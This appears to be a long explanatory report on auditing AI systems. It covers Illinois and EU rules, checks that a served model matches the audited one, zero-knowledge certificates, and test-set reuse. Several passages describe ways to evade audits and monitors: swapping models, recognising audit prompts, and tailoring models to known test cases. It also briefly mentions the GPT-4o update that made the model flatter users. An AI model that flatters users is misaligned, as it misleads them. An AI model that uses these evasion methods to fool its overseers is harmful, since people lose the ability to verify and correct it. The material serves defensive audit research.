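Developers of the largest general-purpose models release new versions too often for a yearly freeze, and neither Illinois nor the EU has asked them for one. Illinois instead requires audits under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, developers must hire an outside auditor every year if they train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

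The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, including whether it has followed the safety framework it must write and publish. She also assesses the developer's internal controls. She doesn't certify any particular model, so her report doesn't lapse when the developer changes one.

Under a separate duty, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A wider refusal gap at a lender would not meet that definition. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the first audits.

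The developer's own framework explains when a modification is substantial. The developer has 30 days after a material change to the framework to publish the new text and its reasons. On a plain reading, it could raise the threshold for "substantial" on Monday, release a modified model without a report on Tuesday, and publish the new criterion four weeks later. An auditor might well object, but perhaps not until the following year. Requiring developers to publish a new criterion before relying on it would prevent this.

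Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers of the most capable models write a report for the AI Office on why each model's risks are acceptable. They must update it whenever they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this reasoning. Further training, access to new tools or more computing power per answer could do so. If a deliberate change to the model is the cause, the developer must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change, but it can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still apply.

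The developer also has to update the report every six months for its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code's criteria. Each update needs a version number, a date and a list of what changed and why. The developer normally has five business days to give the update to the AI Office, but can take up to 15 more if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report at once.

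The code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are binding. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected only 5 to 15 developers to fall under these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

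These update duties also cover changes that a weight freeze doesn't prevent and a hash of the weights wouldn't detect. A developer may have to reassess an unchanged model if it gives the model access to a web browser, if a similar model causes a serious incident, or if researchers find better ways to test for a danger.

The code and the Illinois law share a weakness, which is that the developer judges which changes are material. OpenAI mistakenly thought the update that made GPT-4o flatter users was subtle, and it could have made the same mistake under either rule. A hash can't distinguish a trivial change from a serious one, but it doesn't depend on the developer's opinion. Auditors could use hashes alongside these rules. If the hashes didn't match, auditors would know the model had changed, and the developer would then have to explain why the change did or didn't need a new assessment.

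### What a freeze costs

Akhtyamov's simulations give a rough idea of how many errors a frozen system makes after the rules change. After a change of medium severity, the frozen system went on flagging more than a quarter of harmless cases. An engineer who installed the right repair after 2,000 cases allowed 293 to 455 more errors than an immediate repair would have, while the automatic system with the gate allowed 82 to 236 more. The 2,000-case delay is an assumption, so these figures show how errors accumulate during a wait, but not that software is faster than engineers.

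Security faults can be worse because people look for them. Suppose someone finds in April that including a certain sentence in a loan application's statement of purpose makes the lender's model return a score of 700. If the whole system is frozen until March, anyone who hears about the trick can use it until then. If only the weights are frozen, the lender can add a filter, though it might not catch rewordings of the sentence.

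Some findings can also become false during a freeze. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that assurance about a model's behaviour decays quickly as people invent new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). They expect assurance about logging and access controls to last longer, and assurance about a company's governance to last longest. A refusal gap on 5,000 fixed applications should stay about the same if the whole system is unchanged, but a finding in March that testers couldn't get past the safeguards may be wrong by May even if nobody has touched the system.

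A freeze also keeps improvements from users. Gomez and colleagues put major releases by frontier developers at roughly one every 110 days, so a year's freeze would last longer than three such intervals. Developers might save up their changes and release them together after each audit, which would make it harder for the auditor to work out which change caused a problem.

A common-sense reply is to allow emergency changes if the developer logs them and has the system retested. Brundage and colleagues favour a similar approach for frontier companies. They would keep periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance, while adding reviews after major events and automatic monitoring of things that change fast.

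The GPT-4o update shows why a freeze's timing and emergency rules matter. A freeze in force on 24 April 2025 would have stopped OpenAI from releasing the flattering version, but one that began two days later would have kept that version in place. An emergency rule could treat OpenAI's two repairs, the new system prompt and the return to the previous version, differently. Going back to a version that has already passed an audit is fairly safe, so a developer could do it at any time and log it. A new system prompt is a new configuration, so it would need a short test before release and the full one soon afterwards.

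If the developer alone decides what counts as an emergency, it could use the exception for any change. One answer is to flag the certificate until the full test is complete, as in live certification, and to require the developer to withdraw the change if it misses a deadline. A developer that called every release an emergency would then rarely have an unflagged certificate, though this would deter it only if customers or regulators cared about the flag.

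Whether to freeze a model depends largely on how much time and labor a new test takes. The lender's test is automatic and runs on 5,000 invented applications, so the lender could reasonably repeat it after every change and leave its engineers free to make repairs. A full assessment of a frontier model requires scarce specialists and delays the release, which makes a short freeze or an advance plan more attractive.

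When tests are easy to repeat, a developer can keep trying until something passes. Akhtyamov's gate applies the same margin however many edits the system tries. An edit with no effect can pass by chance about once in 40 attempts, so 100 useless edits would produce two or three apparent improvements. An auditor who allows unlimited retests therefore needs a wider margin or fresh test cases, and a log that includes the failed attempts.

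## Checking that the model being served is the one that was audited

A developer can keep the audited weights on one machine and answer customers from another that runs different weights. Suppose the auditor hashed reader-2's weights in March, and in July the developer shows her a file with the same hash. She knows that the developer still has the file, but not that it produced the score a lender received that morning. To check that, she needs evidence tied to the model's answers.

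Customers can't gather much of this evidence alone. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for rented models, found only one defence against substitution that works without the developer's help, a statistical comparison between the service's answers and answers from reference weights. If the weights are secret, customers can only fingerprint the service's behaviour over time. The stronger methods need the developer to commit to a model in advance and later prove that particular answers came from it.

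### How many answers to check

Proving that every answer came from the audited model takes a lot of computation, so auditors check a random sample. Suppose 1% of reader-2's answers come from another model, and a check always recognises such an answer. One random check misses the swap with probability 0.99, and 300 independent checks all miss it with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of catching at least one swapped answer. If the penalty for getting caught is €1 million, the developer's expected penalty is about €950,000.

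The number of checks needed depends on the share s of answers that are swapped and the chance d that a check detects a swapped answer. A 95% chance of catching the developer takes about 3/(s × d) checks. If 1% of answers are swapped, that means 600 checks when d is 50% and 30,000 when d is 1%. The size of the service hardly matters, since 300 checks work about as well for a million answers as for a billion.

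The sample also has to come from answers to the lender's real requests. A developer might swap the model only for statements written in Turkish. If these make up 1% of the lender's requests, 300 answers drawn at random from its records will probably include some, whereas a test on 300 invented German statements would miss the swap. The developer must also be unable to tell which requests the auditor will check. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) considers providers that recognise published audit prompts and send them to the genuine model. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the sample after the answers have gone out, as long as the developer has already committed to how it produced each one.

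### Committed scores

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, combine random checks with a commitment for every answer.

1. The developer publishes a hash of a reference model, which is the claimed model run at full numerical precision.
2. For every answer, the server saves the model's raw scores behind each choice of token. It sends the customer a hash of these scores along with the answer.
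3. The auditor sends requests that look like a customer's. Once she has an answer, she identifies herself and demands a proof.
4. The developer runs the reference model on the same request and forces it to choose the tokens that the server chose. At each step it measures the distance between the saved scores and the reference model's scores.
5. The developer gives the auditor the distances. It also proves that it used the committed model and scores, and that those scores lead to the answer and to the number of tokens it billed.

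Step 4 deals with rounding noise, which can change a model's answers even when the model itself hasn't changed. If rounding changes the third word, the rest of the answer may change too, and the auditor learns little from comparing the two texts word by word. When both runs follow the same words, the remaining differences are mostly small differences in the scores.

The main measure is total variation distance. To compute it, the developer turns the server's scores and the reference model's scores into probabilities, adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum. If the server gives "stable" a probability of 68% and "unstable" 32%, and the reference model gives them 70% and 30%, the distance is 0.02. If the server's probabilities are 50% and 50%, the distance is 0.2. An answer fails when too large a share of its steps exceeds a set distance.

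To set these two limits, the developer runs the claimed model and a cheaper version of it on a prescribed set of questions. The auditor then picks the pair of limits with the fewest expected false alarms that still catches at least 5% of the cheaper version's answers.

Guo and colleagues tried this on 1,500 questions in mathematics and general knowledge. They counted it as cheating to replace the model with a smaller one or to store its numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which saves computing power but loses some precision. The table covers two of their four models, and the last column gives ranges across the three sets of questions.

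| Claimed model | Model in use | Steps with a distance above 0.1 | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | The same, 16-bit | 0.017% | None |
| Llama 3 70B | The same, 8-bit | 1.7% | 5.3–9.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 11% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | The same, 16-bit | 0.17% | None |
| Qwen3-32B | The same, 8-bit | 4.8% | 1.3–3.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 28% | 96–97% |

A smaller model is therefore easy to catch, but most answers from an 8-bit version of the model pass. Guo and colleagues compensate by running many checks. They assume that a dishonest developer cheats on at least 10% of requests and that each check detects 1% of bad answers, so about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. To protect honest developers, they reject a service only if at least four of a day's 3,000 checks fail. An honest service would fail this test less than once in ten million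 days, while a service that cheats on 10% of requests would fail it on about one day in three.

This result depends heavily on the 10% assumption. A developer that used the 8-bit version for only 1% of requests would average 0.3 hits a day and reach four in one day about once in ten years. Adding up the hits over a month would work better, since this developer would produce about nine and an honest one at most about one. But a monthly count relies more heavily on the false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, which Guo and colleagues extrapolated from a fitted curve because they saw no false alarms in a few thousand answers.

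Saving and hashing the scores reduced the server's output by 0.3% to 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, so 3,000 proofs a day take as much running time as 1.2 to 2.7 million answers. That would add less than 0.3% to the running time of a service that handles a billion requests a day, but a service with 100,000 requests would spend far longer on proofs than on answers and would need a smaller sample.

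*IMMACULATE* claims in its abstract to offer detection "without trusted hardware", but the trial relied on such hardware, using an enclave on an Intel processor instead of cryptography to produce the proofs in step 5. The design still has the practical advantage of not needing enclaves on the graphics chips (GPUs) that serve customers. A purely cryptographic version would need much more computation to prove each checked answer.

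Guo and colleagues also did not test the routine updates that cause most audit drift. A developer that retrains reader-2 on new data gets a model of the same size and precision with slightly different weights. Its distances from the audited model could be smaller than those of an 8-bit version, in which case the check would rarely flag it.

### Features committed before the request

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) uses evidence from inside the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) translates the activity at one layer of a model into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each token, the developer keeps the 32 strongest features and their strengths. The developer hashes these together with the model's name and hashes of the prompt and the answer, combines the results in a Merkle tree, and sends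 the root to the customer with the answer. The verifier then picks random positions in the text and asks the developer to open the commitments at those positions.

The order matters because an earlier scheme, SVIP, has a loophole. In SVIP, the verifier asks for a summary of the model's internal activity after the developer has answered, so a dishonest developer can serve customers from a model that is cheaper to run and use the audited one only when a verifier asks. Under Liu's protocol, the developer has to commit to features for every answer before it knows which answers anyone will inspect. It can't substitute features from the audited model later, because they wouldn't match the root.

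Liu compared the two approaches on 11 substitute models. The SVIP-style check accepted all 11, and the new protocol rejected them all. The SVIP-style check was almost bound to accept them, because the dishonest developer answered it using the true model. Those acceptances illustrate the loophole but aren't independent evidence of how often anyone would use it.

The verifier checks the opened features against a public library of 96 probes. These are short prompts that researchers associate with known mechanisms in language models, such as continuing a repeated pattern, doing arithmetic or working out whom a pronoun refers to. For each probe, the library lists the true model's 32 strongest features, with their average strength μ and their usual variation σ across number formats and software. An opened feature of strength f scores |f − μ|/σ, so a feature with μ = 5.0, σ = 0.2 and f = 5.3 scores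 1.5. The verifier averages these scores over features and probes, and rejects the session if the average exceeds a fixed limit.

The limit is the highest score among honest runs, which was 1.509 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.09 for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. All 17 substitutes for these three small models scored above it. Unrelated models scored at least 34 times the limit on Qwen3-1.7B. The closest substitute, at 2.8 times the limit, was a smaller Qwen model that Liu had trained to imitate the true model's internal activity. That training cost about 32 cents, but it made the substitute noticeably worse at predicting text. A developer could afford to spend far more on training, and Liu did not test a substitute with full retraining.

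The commitments added 18.5% to the running time when the server handled one request at a time, but at most 2.1% when it handled 32 together. Each request needed 224 bytes of extra data.

The rate of false alarms is much less certain. The limit was the highest score among the 112 honest runs on Qwen3-1.7B, so none of them could have exceeded it. An earlier limit of 1.13 came from 64 runs. It had to go up after Liu added 48 runs with new random seeds, because 24 of the combined runs exceeded it. The honest runs were also synthetic, so they don't show how often an honest developer would fail on ordinary customers' requests.

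Liu also argues that a developer can't invent features that pass without running the true model. Liu calculates that even the best possible set of 32 features scores 44.2 on Qwen3-1.7B, 29 times the limit. But the calculation compares a single set with all 96 probes, and it covers every possible set, including an honest one. Honest runs scored at most 1.509, so they must have been scored differently, presumably by comparing each probe only with the features its own prompt produced. If so, a forger who recognised the prompt could copy the published averages and score close to zero. Secret probes, which Liu leaves to later work, would make that harder.

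A developer can also run the true model only to produce the commitment, while serving customers answers from another model. Liu acknowledges this and relies on the expense to deter it. On a single GPU, the deception took 97% as long as honest service, so a developer trying to save money on computing would gain almost nothing. But if a developer wants different answers, such as those of a retrained reader-2 that wins more customers by approving riskier loans, running the audited model alongside it could be a minor expense. The proof in *IMMACULATE* is stronger here, because the committed scores have to lead to the tokens that the customer received.

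The choice of layer leaves another gap. In the Gemma trials, the features came from a layer a little less than halfway through the model. Later layers can't affect the activity there, so a developer could retrain only the second half of the model and still produce exactly the right features for any text. The method is also untested on larger models. The largest model in the trials had 9 billion parameters (weights), while Liu's motivating example is a developer that sells a model with 70 billion and serves one with 7 billion.

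### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running the model on an input) removes the need for statistical limits. In the basic arrangement, described in *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the developer publishes a Merkle root of its weights. The auditor sends an input and receives an output with a proof that the committed weights produced it from that input. The developer still sees the prompt, as it would with any hosted model.

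*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites a figure of almost 15 minutes for proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, but two systems published in November 2026 are much faster.

One is FlashProve, which Anthropic introduced in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). It hides the weights and works on a version of Llama 4 Maverick with about 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion. Pogorelec gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). By default, a proof covers only the model's most likely next token after a given text. That would be a severe limit for a chatbot but perhaps not for reader-2, whose whole answer is a score that may fit in one or two tokens.

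The other, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), proved complete answers from models with about 30 billion parameters, including every token, the stopping rule and the random choice of words. The seed for the random choices depends partly on a number from the customer, so the developer can't try many seeds and keep the answer it prefers. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long to generate as the answers, and each proof cost 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Proving a million such requests would cost $64,000, but proving a random sample of 300 would cost about $19.

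An exact proof detects almost every swapped answer, including one from a slightly retrained model, so if 1% of answers are swapped, 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If those answers come from an 8-bit version of the model, committed scores would need about 30,000 checks to give the same chance.

These proof systems can't prove that ordinary floating-point arithmetic was done correctly, since its results vary with the hardware and the batch, so the developer has to serve a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. On a standard text, Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The auditor therefore has to test the whole-number version, because an audit of the original would certify a different system.

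Sable is also not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that its proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, and intends the current version for models whose weights are public. For such models, Carrone, Kingston and colleagues offer CommitLLM, a protocol that needs less computation. It added 12% to 14% to the work of serving the model, and a customer could check an answer from Llama 70B on an ordinary processor in 1.3 milliseconds per token.

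### Enclaves, and what each method covers

An attested enclave adds far less overhead than a proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead on NVIDIA's GPUs at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Guo and colleagues cite about 20% from another test on the H100 chip. With any of these overheads, a developer could cover every answer instead of a sample.

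*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the attestation covers the software loaded at launch. The attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, enclaves have tended to keep overhead very low even when this makes them less resistant to physical attacks. This is a problem for audits because a developer that runs its own data centre has both the motive to cheat and physical access to the machines.

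| Method | Extra work for the developer | What the auditor has to trust | What it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMACULATE | Up to 1%, plus 400–900 times the answer's running time per audit | An Intel enclave (in the trial), the estimated error rates, and that audits look like ordinary requests | Weights, prompt, tokens and token count |
| Committed feature traces | 2.1% at batch 32 | Limits set on small models, and that the developer only wants to save money | Features at one layer, and through them part of the weights |
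| FlashProve | 70–95 times | Cryptography and the proof software | Weights and, by default, one token |
| Sable | 41–50 times | Cryptography and the proof software | Weights, prompt, every token, sampling and stopping |
| Attested enclave | From near zero to about 20% | The chip's manufacturer, and nobody tampering with the machine | All software measured at launch |

Only the enclave readily covers the whole serving configuration. The developer can put the filters, the system prompt and the decoding settings into the measured software, along with an instruction to load only weights with a specified hash. The measurement doesn't cover anything the program fetches later, such as documents from a search, unless the program checks that too.

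The proofs cover the model but not the software around it. If a filter rewrites reader-2's answer after the model produces it, a proof about the model's output remains valid. The developer also puts a system prompt in front of the lender's text, so the proof has to cover both, and the auditor has to know that the system prompt is the one she tested in March. The developer could commit to the system prompt separately and include that commitment in each proof.

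Enclaves have a loophole similar to SVIP's, because a developer could show the auditor an attested machine and serve the lender from an ordinary one. To prevent this, the lender's own software has to check the attestation whenever it connects and send its requests through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. Even then, the attestation covers reader-2's score but not the cutoff, which the lender applies on its own computers.

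## Why the model must be fixed before the developer sees the test

Proofs and enclaves can show that a lender's score came from the model the auditor tested in March, but not that the March test was a good guide to that model. If the developer of reader-2 had the test cases before it finished training, it could have built a model that does well on those cases and badly on others. Later proofs wouldn't reveal this, because they only confirm that lenders are getting the model that was tested.

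### Certificates in zero knowledge

Many developers won't let an auditor see their weights or training data. With zero-knowledge proofs, the developer can run the audit itself and prove the result. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) described ZKAudit, an early system of this kind for neural networks.

1. The developer publishes a hash of every training example. A public source of random numbers decides the order in which training will use them.
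2. The developer trains the model and proves in zero knowledge that it carried out each training step correctly on the committed data.
3. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
4. A user then sends an audit function, which is any calculation on the data and the weights. The developer publishes the answer and a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

The user learns the model's architecture but not its weights or data. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds, while producing one took up to 328 seconds for a single training step on one image. A copyright check on an image classifier with 1,020 training images cost $108.

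The proofs cover the training, so a developer can't commit to one dataset and train on another. But the developer can choose what goes into the dataset, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit doesn't protect against manipulated training data.

### A valid certificate for a bad model

A certificate might prove that a committed model got at least 95% of a list of cases right, but the auditor wants to know how the model will do on other cases. Luck and colleagues showed how much a model's accuracy on the listed cases can differ from its accuracy on others when the developer has the list before committing to a model.

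In this attack, the developer prepares training data that makes the model behave one way on the listed cases and another way elsewhere. It then trains the model honestly on that data, so even a proof of training is valid. The proof of accuracy is also valid, because the model gets the listed cases right.

The experiments used decision trees on six public datasets, two of them about credit. In most trials the audit set had 1,000 cases. In one attack, the model scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on fresh cases from the same source. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so the model did worse on the fresh cases than a coin toss, which would have got about half of them right.

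Fairness audits failed in the same way. On three datasets, the gap between men and women was close to zero in the audit but close to 100 points on fresh cases, so the model was deciding almost entirely by sex. In another trial, the model turned down nearly everyone outside the audit set, while its refusal rate inside the set looked normal.

Luck and colleagues proved that a broad class of comparisons between the training data and the test data can't reliably detect the attack. They also tried two standard statistical tests, one for differences in averages and one for differences in spread, and neither flagged any of the forged datasets.

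The evidence for neural networks is weaker. On employment data, a network averaged 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on fresh cases over ten runs. That 19-point gap could still turn a fail into a pass, but Luck and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they didn't test a language model. They also report that knowing a small part of the audit set can be enough. Their experiments varied the known share together with the amount of mislabelled training data, so it's hard to say how small a leak would matter.

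### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. They chose the nine as examples, so this doesn't mean that two thirds of all schemes have the problem.

Three of the schemes are vulnerable because the developer supplies the data behind the certificate. Confidential-PROFITT proves that a decision tree is fair on the developer's own training data. In P2NIA, the developer generates artificial test cases from its training data and hands them over with the model's answers. Confidential-DPproof certifies that the developer trained the model with a standard method for protecting people's privacy. A developer can undermine that protection by the data it chooses, without knowing anything about a test.

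Another three (zkCNN, ezDPS and a decision-tree scheme by Zhang, Fang and colleagues) are vulnerable if the auditor uses public test data, because the developer could have studied the data for years before committing to a model. All three prove a model's accuracy on a given test set but don't specify when the developer may see that set, and the papers suggest public datasets as one option.

The remaining three resist the attack. FairProof issues a separate certificate for each customer's case, so the developer has no test set to prepare for. OATH adds checks on real customers' requests to the initial audit. In *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022), the developer commits to its model before the client reveals the test. Both sides also pay a deposit. If the developer proves the promised accuracy, the client pays for the service.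 Otherwise, the developer loses its deposit.

Luck and colleagues object to these schemes because a proof about one set of cases doesn't show how the model will do on others. They found no errors in the cryptography. The objection applies even to the three resistant schemes, which give no formal guarantee beyond the cases or requests they check.

### Commit, sample, prove

Luck and colleagues' own protocol puts the commitment first.

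1. The developer commits to its finished model and sends the auditor the commitment.
2. The auditor then draws a fixed number of cases at random from the population she cares about and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer runs the committed model on those cases and proves in zero knowledge that the result meets the pass mark.
4. The auditor checks the proof and records a pass or a fail for that commitment.

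The developer can still train the model however it likes, but it has to do so without knowing the test cases. It therefore can't tailor the model to them, and the test result is a fair estimate of how the model does on other cases from the same population. The auditor no longer needs a proof of training to check a claim about accuracy or fairness.

The test cases have to be independent of the model, and drawing them after the model is fixed doesn't guarantee that. In ZKAudit, the user sends the audit function after the developer has committed to the model, which is the right order. But if that function tests the model on a well-known public benchmark, the developer may have prepared for it before committing.

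The pass mark needs some tolerance, because a random sample can be unusually easy or hard. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%. She draws 10,000 cases and passes any model that gets up to 7% of them wrong. Luck and colleagues calculate that a model with a true error rate of 5% or less would then fail less than once in 1,000 audits, and one with a true error rate above 9% would pass less than once in 1,000. There is no such guarantee for rates between 5% and 9%. Narrowing that range to between 5% and 7% would take 40,000 cases.

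*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same order to language models. The auditor announces the measure and the acceptable range, the developer commits to its weights, and the auditor chooses the texts only after that. A proof for a 512-token text would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Proving 738 such texts one after another for the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 27 hours on one GPU. These times are sums of separate measurements of a model's main operations on artificial data, so a complete proof could take longer.

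A fresh test can't support every claim. To check a claim about how the developer protected people's privacy in training, the auditor has to trust the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that all the people in a dataset could sign their own records, but they leave an efficient version to later work. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, certify a model's quality by measuring how it responds to small changes in its weights. The measure exposed some overfitted and sabotaged models that had good test scores, but it uses the training data, which Tan and colleagues assume someone has authenticated.

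### How many cases an auditor needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a sample size that works for any model. To estimate a pass rate within a margin ε, with at most a probability δ of missing by more, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent random cases. For a margin of five points and 95% confidence, both ε and δ are 0.05. The logarithm of 40 is about 3.69, and dividing it by 0.005 gives 737.8, so she needs 738 cases. If reader-2 handles 690 of them correctly, or 93.5%, she can say with 95% confidence that its rate in the whole population is between 88.5% and 98.5%.

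As with random checks on answers, the number of cases needed depends on the margin of error and hardly at all on the size of the population. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used Hoeffding's bound to check whether a film recommender was ranking an item lower than it should. They drew 600 samples for a five-point margin and 14,979 for a one-point margin, which corresponds to 90% confidence. The proofs cost $0.42 and $10.59. The actual errors were only 1.1 and 0.1 points. The bound has to hold for every possible model, so it's often much too cautious for a particular one.

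The lender's auditor measures a gap between two refusal rates, each with its own sampling error. Luck and colleagues' bound for gaps requires far more cases, as these sample sizes for 95% confidence show.

| Margin | Cases for one rate | Cases for a gap, in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 738 | 3,506 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 21,911 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 87,641 |

The auditor in the running example has 2,500 applications from men and 2,500 from women, which gives a margin of 5.9 points. A measured gap of two points would therefore guarantee only that the true gap is below 7.9 points.

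She can do better because her applications come in matched pairs. Suppose the lender refuses only the woman in 100 of the 2,500 pairs and only the man in 50. The gap is 50/2,500, or two percentage points. The usual approximation for paired data gives a margin of about one point, so the true gap is probably between one and three points. Even so, a lender that passes with a measured gap of exactly two points may well be over the limit.

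### Using the same test again

In Luck and colleagues' protocol, the developer receives the test cases in step 2 because it needs them to produce the proof. The developer already knows these cases when it trains its next model, so the auditor needs a new sample for the next audit. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if the auditor uses public data, or reuses a test set after the developer has learned much of it.

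Hiding the test cases from the developer, for example inside protected hardware, removes only part of the problem, because the results can still leak information. A developer that submits many versions and keeps whichever changes raise the score will gradually fit its model to the quirks of the hidden cases. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes this effect and offers a safer way to reuse a hidden test set. The general approach is to add noise to the reported results so that each one reveals less about individual cases.

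Suppose the developer updates reader-2 every month, and the auditor wants all twelve results in a year to be within five points, with 95% confidence overall. If the developer fixed all twelve models before seeing any result, one set of 1,235 cases would be enough. In the formula, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2T/δ) for T models, which is ln(480) here. But *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) points out that this guarantee no longer holds when one model depends on the results of an earlier one. The straightforward remedy is to use a new set of 1,235 cases every month, or 14,820 a year.

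Some evidence suggests that reuse does less harm in practice. Researchers have tested image classifiers on public benchmarks such as ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for years. When others built new test sets in the same way, scores generally fell, but models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that overfitting from repeated use was limited or absent.

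That is reassuring for people who want to rank models, but an auditor with a fixed pass mark has to care about the fall in scores, whatever caused it. These researchers also weren't trying to pass an audit with a bad model. An auditor might reasonably reuse a test a few times if she trusts the developer, but not if the developer has a motive to cheat.

### Which population the result describes

All these guarantees assume that the auditor draws her cases at random from the population she wants to describe. The lender's auditor uses invented applications, so however many she tests, her sample describes the applications her method produces, and real applicants may be different.

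*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) shows how to allow for this difference. If the total variation distance (the measure IMMACULATE applies to a model's scores) between invented and real applications is at most τ, a pass rate accurate to within ε for the invented applications is accurate to within ε + τ for the real ones. With 738 cases and a distance of 0.1, the margin grows from 5 points to 15. Finding τ requires a separate study of real applications, which could need a large sample. Without that study, the certificate covers only the invented applications.

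Fresh cases don't correct a bad measure either. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a language model judge that favours answers in a certain style. With a larger sample, the test would only measure that preference more precisely.

The mix of applicants can also change after the audit. Suppose the refusal gap is one point among employees and nine points among the self-employed, and 10% of both male and female applicants are self-employed. The overall gap is 1.8 points, so the lender passes. By July the self-employed share has risen to 30%, perhaps because the lender has started advertising to small businesses. The gap is now 3.4 points, although the weights, the cutoff and every hash are the same as in March.

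*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured the effect of such changes on systems that answer only when they are confident enough. In one test, requests outside the system's scope made up 6.25% of the original evaluation data. When their share rose to 30%, only 75.3% of the unadjusted system's answers were correct. Adjusting the system for the exact new mix raised this to 93.5%, but it then answered only 45.5% of requests.

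A change in the right answers is harder to correct for when the requests stay the same. In lending, this would happen if applicants with the same finances began to default more often. The lender's predictions of repayment would get worse, but its refusal gap would stay the same because a frozen model makes the same decisions. An auditor who had certified both the model's accuracy and its refusal gap would have to withdraw only the claim about accuracy.

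Monitoring may not catch this kind of change in time. In the tests in *Available Guardrails*, it detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. The lender can spot a change in its mix of applicants much more easily, by counting the self-employed each month. If their share moves well away from their share in the March sample, the auditor should draw a new sample without waiting for the next annual audit.

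## Keeping the test questions hidden from the developer

An auditor who tests reader-2 through the developer's interface reveals her questions to the developer. She could avoid this by running the test on her own machines, but developers rarely hand over the weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to keep a benchmark secret. They describe a pilot in which Google put a model into an enclave and two outside evaluators put in their questions. The setup was meant to prevent each side from seeing what the other had put in.

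### The Llama 4 leaderboard episode

Part of the motive came from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Anyone can enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few developers could test many unreleased versions there in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

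Picking the best score helps even if the versions are identical, because the votes are noisy. Singh and colleagues entered two copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would average about 21 points above the true score. The gain is larger when the versions differ, but it's unclear how much larger. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Several of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

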